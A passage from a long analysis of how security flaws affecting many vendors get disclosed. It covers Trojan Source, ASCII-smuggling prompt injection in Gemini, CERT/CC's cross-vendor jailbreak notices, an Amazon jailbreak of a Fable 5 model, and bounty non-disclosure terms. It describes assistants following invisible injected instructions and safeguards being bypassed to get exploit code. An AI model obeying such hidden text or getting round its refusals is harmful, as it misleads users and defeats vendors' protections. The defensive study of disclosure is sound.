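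The researchers could ask on the platform for one of the client's own employees to look at the report, and the employee usually saw that it was relevant. Some companies that ran their own reporting systems also stalled or ignored the report, and in those cases the researchers turned to people they already knew. A finder without such contacts might well have given up, and the vendor would have recorded a prompt answer to a harmless report.

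Nine of the first 13 recipients ran bug bounties. Five paid bounties of $525 to $5,000, totaling $11,232, though two of the five had refused at first.

### Bounties and coordinators pull in different directions

Answering vendors' questions had been a full-time job for several weeks when the researchers asked CERT/CC for help on 9 September. CERT/CC accepted the case the same day. It brought in more vendors and gave everyone a shared message board, which some vendors had already asked for so that they could plan their fixes together.

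Companies typically don't pay bounties for flaws reported to them through CERT/CC. A finder who wants the money does better to report to each paying company separately and bring in a coordinator late or never. Vendors without bounties then have less time to prepare. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, calls this misalignment of incentives potentially dangerous. Boucher recommends that bounty programmes also pay for reports made through shared channels. This seems right, because a vendor gets the same information either way and is safer when the software it depends on gets fixed.

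CVE identifiers helped more than the researchers expected. Several recipients had the authority to issue one, but none did, perhaps because they did not want to be associated with a flaw that affected the whole industry's products. MITRE issued two on the day the researchers asked. Vendors then became noticeably more attentive, although MITRE did not appear to have judged whether the flaw was real.

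Some open-source projects had no private channel for vulnerability reports. One was GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). Boucher found that companies such as Red Hat were the best way to reach these projects because they employ many of the contributors. Those contributors can write a fix privately and release it on the day of publication.

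The embargo held fairly well. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, searched more than a billion code changes for signs of the attack. It found, among other things, that two recipients of the confidential report had been trying out the technique in public before the agreed date.

### Which toolmakers acted

Either the programming language or the tool that displays the code can block Trojan Source. Boucher points out that this lets each side blame the other.

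| Product | Response described by Boucher |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warns about direction controls, but not about look-alikes or invisible characters |
| Bitbucket | Displays direction controls as visible codes |
| GitLab | Marks direction controls and suspicious look-alikes |
| Visual Studio Code | Highlights direction controls and suspicious look-alikes |
| Rust | Added a warning on the day of publication; already warned about look-alikes |
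| GCC | Added a warning later, on by default |
| LLVM | Added checks to a separate tool, not to its compiler |
| Julia | Banned unclosed direction controls after publication, with no advance notice |
| Python | Said it might deal with the problem in a future version |
| Go, C# | Made no commitment |
| Java, Node.js | Said it was not a bug |

Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the flaw lay in code written to confuse reviewers and that the Java team did not make review tools. The maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, objected that a false alarm could stop a working program, because Node.js checks code only when running it. They recommended scanning the code beforehand.

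Oracle's argument has some merit, because a warning on GitHub protects Java code as well as code in any other language. But a project can't control which editor each reviewer uses, and all its code has to go through the compiler. Rust and GCC showed that compilers could warn about the problem.

### Why the language-system vendors did less

Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure* reports that when Boucher and Anderson gave a talk in 2022, only one of the four language-system suppliers, Google, had done anything. Microsoft was reportedly working on a fix. Boucher's thesis, submitted in December 2023, still listed Google as the only one that had acted. By then, Google Translate appeared to resist look-alike and invisible characters, but reordering attacks still worked.

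Boucher suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Data scientists, unlike operating system developers, mostly don't expect to ship urgent patches. Customers expect less reliability from language systems. The press also wrote far more about Trojan Source than about Bad Characters. He also thinks that security teams and machine-learning teams each expect the other to deal with a flaw that isn't clearly either team's responsibility.

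The cost of retraining explains only part of the delay. The researchers had proposed removing a standard set of invisible characters before the text reaches the model, which requires no retraining. They also tested a broader defence that turned the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters or reordering, and most that used look-alike characters, but it lowered the translation score by about 6 per cent. A vendor could reasonably reject this broader defence, but removing invisible characters would have had little downside for many uses.

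The comparison between the two groups is also weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Nine of 19 toolmakers promised a fix, as did one of four language-system suppliers. Assigning those ten promises at random among the 23 recipients would give the language group one or none about 40 per cent of the time. If Microsoft had finished its fix, the language group would have had the better record.

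The researchers also treated the two groups differently. They reported to the toolmakers through official channels, then used a coordinator, CVE identifiers and a fixed publication date. For Bad Characters, they wrote only to people they knew at the affected companies, because they assumed that bounty programmes would not accept flaws in machine learning. These companies therefore did not face some of the pressure that eventually moved the toolmakers. The possible harm differed too, since most companies find a hidden back door in widely used software more alarming than a bad translation.

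Google and Microsoft offer a better comparison, because each had teams in both groups. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code but made no commitment for its programming language, C#, and Boucher saw no change in its language systems. At Google, the language system Translate improved, while the team behind the Go programming language made no commitment. Company policy can't explain these differences. The outcome seems to have depended on whether a particular team regarded the flaw as its own problem, which fits Boucher's point about ownership.

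### Academic habits

Spring and Householder had expected difficulty getting finders to cooperate. Researchers studying attacks on machine learning commonly published without warning anyone, and it was unclear whether academics under pressure to publish would agree to wait.

Boucher and Anderson waited until the agreed date to publish Trojan Source, which may have hurt the paper's chances at a leading conference. The date fell during the conference's anonymous review, and the publicity revealed who had written the paper. The reviewers gave this as one reason for rejecting it. Another leading conference later accepted it. Boucher proposes that reviewers avoid looking up press coverage, so that finders don't have to choose between warning the public and having their work reviewed.

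Advice for language researchers has since moved towards disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. For open-weight models, it recommends making the best possible effort to reach the developer or the site that hosts the model.

### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

In 2021, a hidden character could make a language system mistranslate text or miss an insult. With today's assistants, hidden characters can also carry a prompt injection.

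The usual method relies on tags, a little-used block of Unicode that contains an invisible version of each ordinary letter, digit and punctuation mark. The invisible capital A, for instance, is character number 917,569. An attacker can use tags to write a sentence that almost no font displays. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models process these characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. Hiding text this way is called ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tags copy.

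A vendor can block the tags by deleting them from the input, but may need to exempt a few emoji flags that use them. Blocking every invisible character is harder. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters, 130 of which left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. Some of these may be visible in other programs, and some have legitimate uses.

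In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tested the technique on several assistants. Android Authority reported that Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot had protections, but Google's Gemini followed the hidden text. Gemini can read a user's email and calendar in Google Workspace, the company's office software. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, Markopoulos's own account, published under the name vict0ni, describes an attacker sending a calendar invitation with an innocent title such as "Meeting". The user sees only that title, but Gemini also reads the smuggled characters when it describes the event. *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* (Tom's Guide, 2025) adds that the hidden text could replace the organiser's details or insert a link.

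Markopoulos reported this to Google in September 2025, and Google dismissed it, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. Google added that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

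### Was Google right to refuse?

Google's description fits what Markopoulos demonstrated, because Gemini passed on false information that the user still had to believe and act on. Attackers can also hide instructions in white text on a white background, as in an email described in Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025). When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a fake security warning that looked as if it came from Google. Deleting tag characters would not have stopped that attack, because it did not use them.

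But in ordinary social engineering, the victim can examine the message. Here the message looks harmless, and the false statement comes from an assistant that Google supplies. Highlighting the message reveals white text but normally not tag characters. A filter for tag characters would therefore have removed one method that even a careful user could not spot, and three competitors already had some protection against it.

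Google's argument also depends on what Gemini is allowed to do. Android Authority gives the example of a hidden prompt that tells an assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information or send out contact details. If an assistant can take these actions without asking, the attacker no longer has to deceive anyone, and it makes little sense to call the attack social engineering. Markopoulos's calendar demonstration did not go that far. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) applies a stricter standard than Google's, testing whether five leading models follow any hidden instruction, even a harmless one.

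Google's decision contrasts with its earlier work on Translate, which by 2023 appeared to resist invisible characters. If a hidden character causes a bad translation, the fault is plainly in the translator. With Gemini, Google placed the responsibility on the user, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. Google had received the disclosure and answered it, so better delivery would not have changed the result. Piao and colleagues examine how AI vendors in general decide which reports to accept.

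In October 2025 Google had no plans to change Gemini, and it is unclear whether the company has done so since. Markopoulos observed the protections in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot in 2025 tests, and each vendor has since released new models that could behave differently.

### The same characters in ordinary phishing

In September 2026, Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that attackers were also using tag characters to get fraudulent email past Microsoft's filters. An invisible character in the middle of a word such as "funding" stops a filter from matching it, while the recipient sees nothing unusual. Microsoft's security team found these messages while looking for prompt injection. Its detections rose from about 21,000 on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to *Microsoft finds phishers using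 AI prompt-injection trick* (The News International, 2026).

Microsoft had already encountered the idea in 2018, when attackers got malicious links past Office 365's filters by inserting zero-width characters, another invisible kind (*Fall of Giants*, 2021). The 2026 figures show that it is easy to send tag characters to a very large number of mailboxes. Because they count messages that matched a detection rule, they don't measure how many people were deceived, and they are not evidence of mass attacks on AI assistants. An email provider that removes tag characters before delivery protects both its own spam filter and any assistant that later reads the mailbox, whichever company makes it.

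## Jailbreaks that work on many vendors' models

A jailbreak that gets past one model's safeguards can also work on others, probably because companies train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Nobody can list every jailbreak, so vendors can't filter them all out the way an email provider can delete hidden tag characters, which Unicode lists in full.

Anyone who finds a jailbreak that works on several vendors' models has to warn competing companies, some of which do not regard jailbreaks as security flaws. CERT/CC, which had coordinated the disclosure of the leak in graphics chips, handled jailbreaks in much the same way in early 2025.

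### What CERT/CC's notices tell users

Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak in ChatGPT, and CERT/CC told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024. When CERT/CC tried it, ChatGPT removed the prompt and warned that it broke the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* on 30 January 2025, after the usual 45 days, reporting that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

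CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) followed on 25 April. Kuszmar's jailbreak worked on eight companies' assistants, and Jacob Liddle's worked on all of those except Meta's. Almost the same text worked on every affected assistant. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

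| Notice | Vendor | Date CERT/CC told it | Days until publication | Published reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI | 16 December 2024 | 45 | A spokesperson thanked the finder and said OpenAI was always working on robustness | Unknown |
| April | DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | A traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability; DeepSeek will keep improving its protections | Not affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak; unknown for Liddle's |
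| April | Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None | Unknown |
| April | Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None | Unknown |
| April | X (Grok) | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None | Unknown |
| April | Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | No entry | None | No entry |

"Unknown" means little more than that the vendor has not filed a formal statement with CERT/CC. Users can't tell from it whether the vendor read the report or whether the jailbreak still works. The January notice lists OpenAI as "Unknown" on the same page that describes its mitigation and quotes its spokesperson. In April, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but it did not name them and printed only DeepSeek's statement. A company that used Claude or Gemini could not learn from the notice whether its assistant had been changed.

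DeepSeek's status is more misleading. The example it received apparently included what looked like the model's hidden instructions and internal settings. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked, and that the rest was an ordinary jailbreak. CERT/CC then listed DeepSeek as the only vendor not affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak, even though DeepSeek was also the only one to acknowledge it publicly. CERT/CC's own description names DeepSeek among the vendors the jailbreak worked on, which is consistent with the listing only if a jailbreak doesn't count as a vulnerability.

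CERT/CC's machine-readable version makes this worse. Its format allows only "affected" and "not affected", so it omits every vendor marked "Unknown". A security team that imports the file sees only one vendor, DeepSeek, listed as "not affected". The file also has no CVE identifier for either jailbreak.

CERT/CC still got each report to seven vendors, which few finders could do alone. X had seventeen days, about a third of the time OpenAI had, perhaps because CERT/CC learned late that Grok was affected. That may be enough to add a filter to a hosted service, but it leaves little time to recover if a message goes to the wrong inbox.

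### How Amazon's report reached the US government

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was released to the public and had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers within days found a way past some of those safeguards, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both versions on 12 June.

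The dates of the release and return come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Most of what is known about the calls in between comes from reporters' unnamed sources. The fullest accounts are Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

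| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. | Anthropic |
| 9–11 June | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak, and Amazon tells Anthropic. | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it to White House officials on a call about something else. They send him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he speaks to Bessent the same day. | Herrera and Nolan |
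| 11–12 June | At least five other companies also call senior officials. | Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. | Axios, from a source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order that bars all foreign nationals from both models. | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access. | Axios |
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic are in Washington for talks. | Herrera and Nolan |
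| 16 June | The talks have ended with the order still in force. | Herrera and Nolan |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order, and Anthropic announces a new safeguard. | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns. | Anthropic |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

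Amazon therefore seems to have told the vendor before it told the government, as coordinated disclosure requires. But Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to officials, so Anthropic had very little time to investigate before the government knew. Nobody has described an agreed embargo or a plan for who else to tell. Amazon was also an unusual finder because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud.

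It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, but the order named only Anthropic's.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. One official told Axios that officials had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company no details of the threat when setting the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had not explained its concern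 in the letter and had offered only verbal evidence.

Amodei argued on these calls that the jailbreak was narrow. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which summarises Politico's reporting, says officials were not persuaded because they thought Amazon's findings were proof enough. A receptive vendor may decline to act if it explains why, and Anthropic did explain. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no measure of severity that both accepted.

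### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Anthropic models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to examine the code for security problems. The researchers got round the refusal and then, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

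Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and did not accept that it was a bypass, but Anthropic called it a minor one. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic added that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. If so, the vendors' models shared a capability rather than a flaw, and Amazon had no jailbreak to report to OpenAI or Moonshot. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with an OpenAI or Moonshot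 model.

Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this result, but Moussouris's description of the report is consistent with it. The comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, which used known and planted flaws, so it does not show what the same technique would have got from Fable 5 on harder code that weaker models cannot handle. That possibility was closer to the government's concern. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

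### The new classifier and its cost

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within this margin. More serious jailbreaks produce a specific harmful behaviour, and the most serious, called universal jailbreaks, unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as falling within the safety margin.

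Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and it now blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many.

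The order lasted eighteen days, which is short compared with the time AWS, Google and AMD took for most of their repairs to ordinary software. The government's pressure clearly contributed to that speed, but such pressure may also make vendors less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from telling the government about their models, as Nolan reports. A vendor that expects one report to take its main product off the market has a reason to withhold the next one. Anthropic, by contrast, committed on 30 June to notifying the government of significant jailbreaks and sharing its new safeguards for testing. Its list of commitments does not include notifying other vendors whose models a jailbreak affects.

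### A scale for judging severity

Security teams rate ordinary vulnerabilities on a common scale, but AI companies had no equivalent for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

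| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
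| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it private | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it, for example if nobody can mitigate the jailbreak soon or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with others. Because discoverability counts toward the score, a jailbreak can become more severe when somebody posts it online. Keeping an embargo therefore keeps both the score and the risk lower.

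Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of Java software. If a jailbreak had led a model to Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, the attacker would have gained a great deal. Today the attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing. Assessors therefore have to date their ratings and revisit them, especially while new models are coming out every few weeks.

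According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the finding would probably rate CJS-0. That rating method is reasonable, but Anthropic drew up the scale just after a dispute in which such a rating would have helped the company. The government might still have disputed the capability gain, which depends on how much harder the tested tasks could have been.

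The draft also fits shared jailbreaks poorly. None of the four criteria counts how many vendors' models a technique works on, although CERT/CC thought in 2025 that this increased the risk. The capability gain criterion could even lower a shared jailbreak's score. If one input unlocked the same dangerous skill in four companies' models, each company could point to the other three as existing tools and score the gain at zero, even though no attacker had the skill before somebody found the input. Assessors can avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model with what other models do while their safeguards are working. Anthropic says it made this comparison for Amazon's findings, since the other models needed no bypass.

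### Agreements that may keep a second vendor from hearing

Amazon could take its report to anyone, but an independent finder who wants to be paid usually has less freedom. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, examine the terms AI companies offer. Both write from experience as finders. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

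OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for jailbreaks that draw out information about biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Finders must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak outside it without Anthropic's express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

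Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a finder under such an agreement has no clear right to tell a second vendor about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Anthropic could consent, and they cite no case in which a vendor refused. But the finder has to ask, and the second vendor's model stays exposed while the finder waits for an answer. A finder who gives up the bounty can write to every vendor without asking for consent. Finders faced much the same choice over bounties with Trojan Source.

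Anthropic's terms for ordinary software flaws are far more open. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. But the policy covers websites and computer systems, excludes adversarial testing of models, and directs jailbreaks to an email address. Anthropic made the same distinction in its public bug bounty in May 2026. The more open terms seem better suited to jailbreaks, which often work on other companies' models, than to a badly configured Anthropic server, which is usually a problem for Anthropic alone.

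### Reports without answers, and vendors that grade themselves

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for reporting such problems. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is only one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him, as Apple apparently did with the leak in its graphics chips. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

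Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, though they have no evidence that it influenced xAI. If a vendor records that it knew of a danger, people harmed later can use the record to show negligence.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form on which anyone could report a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The claim that finders outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons is therefore too broad. But the form did not cover chemical or nuclear weapons, and one company's form does not address a jailbreak that also works on another company's model, such as Grok. Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme.

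Vendors also decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by rules that the finder cannot see. Anthropic pays its biological bounties according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Vendors like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak low. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many vendors but still finds that they dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each vendor to publish its rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals.

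Anthropic improvised a version of such an appeal when it showed Amazon's report to Moussouris. This was useful, but the vendor chose the expert, and neither the finder nor the government had agreed to accept her judgment. Moussouris does not automatically side with vendors, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement to tell an organisation about its own faults.

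### Google's reasons for not paying

Google began paying people who report flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023, but it excluded jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained why in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its effect on other users hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible.

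Google's staff also had trouble reproducing reports. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a report was wrong, they were testing it badly, or the behaviour appeared only once in a hundred tries. By then, Google had received over 140 reports of other flaws in its AI products. About one in six led to a mitigation, similar to the rate in its wider bounty programme.

These are good reasons not to pay a bounty for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons not to have a proper channel for reporting them. Duplicates matter much less if no money is at stake. A jailbreak that stays within one session still puts people other than the user at risk if the answer is a recipe for a weapon. A vendor that cannot block every jailbreak can still block the ones it hears about. Anthropic also thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible, yet it blocked nearly all uses of Amazon's technique within weeks.

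Google later argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and that people should report them through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form with no promise of action. They couldn't describe the method behind the answer in either case, and they received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

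For the flaws it does accept, Google puts fewer limits on finders than the biological bounties do. As Brown and Jaycox put it, "We buy bugs, not silence." Google pays only if finders give it time to fix a flaw before they publish, but it does not try to control what they disclose afterwards.

### How much secrecy a jailbreak needs

Some secrecy is necessary because once a finder posts a working universal jailbreak on social media, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information before the vendors react. If the jailbreak works on several vendors' models, an attacker can move to whichever vendor reacts last. Changing a model afterwards doesn't take back instructions that somebody has already copied. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

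Requiring permanent silence also has risks, because some finders refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement and publish instead. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their reports. One wrote that the work suited them but the agreement was a lot to ask.

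Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful outputs and complete prompts confidential, but letting finders describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Finders could always tell governments and other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse and fuller use of an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The exception for other vendors seems the easiest to accept, because a second vendor needs the prompt to block it and already has to keep similar secrets about its own model.

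Anthropic has accepted such terms for one kind of jailbreak. When it brought Fable 5 back, it opened a channel on HackerOne for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and finders may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They may also report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only Fable 5.

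Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber terms are more open because the government had put Anthropic under pressure, not because cyberattacks are less dangerous than biological weapons. The timing supports their explanation. Defenders can also patch software once they know how an attacker might break in, while there is no comparable patch for a pathogen. This difference could justify keeping biological answers secret for longer, but not keeping the jailbreak from another vendor. Having separate terms will also be awkward, because a universal jailbreak may produce both attack code and biological information. Its finder could tell Google about it under the cyber terms, but would apparently need Anthropic's permission after submitting the same input to the biological bounty.

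## What vendors refuse to accept: 264 disclosure policies and the Ray dispute

Anthropic's terms for reporting jailbreaks are strict but public, whereas many AI companies publish none. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in 2025 and found that 96 (36 per cent) had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' products may therefore be unable to report it to some of them, and may have to guess whether the others will accept it.

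### How the team chose vendors and read their policies

Companies often exaggerate how much AI their products contain, so Piao and colleagues chose vendors from lists compiled by Gartner, a research firm that many companies consult before buying software. They took Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, including language models, coding assistants, generative AI apps and data-science platforms, and merged the entries so that each vendor appeared once. The sample leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, and the results may not apply to small vendors that build on someone else's model.

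To find each vendor's policy, the team checked bug bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, which websites use to tell finders where to send reports. It then checked the vendor's own site. It may have missed some channels, but a finder who searched less thoroughly would probably miss them too.

Of the 264 vendors, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty and 16 per cent had a policy for accepting reports without paying for them. Another 21 vendors offered little more than an email address. Only 8 per cent of model developers had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, compared with 68 per cent of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

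The team searched the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws for AI-related terms, divided the surrounding text into 422 passages, and sorted them by theme. Two researchers separately sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a score of 0.816 out of a possible 1 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The first author then sorted the rest.

### Which flaws are in scope

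The policies named kinds of AI flaw 140 times, either as in scope, meaning that the vendor accepts reports of them, or as out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or part of it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
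| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of mentions, not of vendors, so the table does not show that 71 per cent of AI vendors accept prompt injections. At most ten policies listed them as in scope, about 4 per cent of the 264 vendors. The other vendors may accept them under general wording, or may not accept them at all. The counts are also so small that some percentages would change a lot if two or three companies changed their policies.

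Still, it is fairly clear that vendors more readily accept flaws they describe by the result, such as a stranger reading a customer's data, than flaws they describe by the technique or the model's output. A prompt injection that leaks private files may therefore have a better chance of being accepted if the finder reports it as a data leak, even when the vendor's policy excludes prompt injection by name.

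Vendors' own interests probably also affect what they accept. Nine of the ten policies that mention model extraction, which threatens a vendor's intellectual property, accept it, whereas only three of eleven policies accept jailbreaks, which mostly threaten other people. This makes multi-party disclosure harder, because a finder who needs to warn five vendors about the same jailbreak may find that most of their policies exclude it.

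Piao and colleagues also recorded vendors' reasons for excluding flaws. Eight vendors wanted evidence of an effect on security, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five cited problems that nobody could reproduce reliably. Four considered the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix the flaw directly.

Asking for evidence of harm is reasonable, since security teams have limited time. The objection that a flaw cannot be fixed is weaker, because a vendor can often mitigate a flaw it cannot remove, as OpenAI did after the reports of memorised text. Calling a behaviour expected is not much of a reason to reject a report, because the designers may have expected the behaviour but misjudged who could trigger it.

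### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Share of 264 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain what they want, 29 that add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy, and 8 that send AI reports to a separate channel without rewards |
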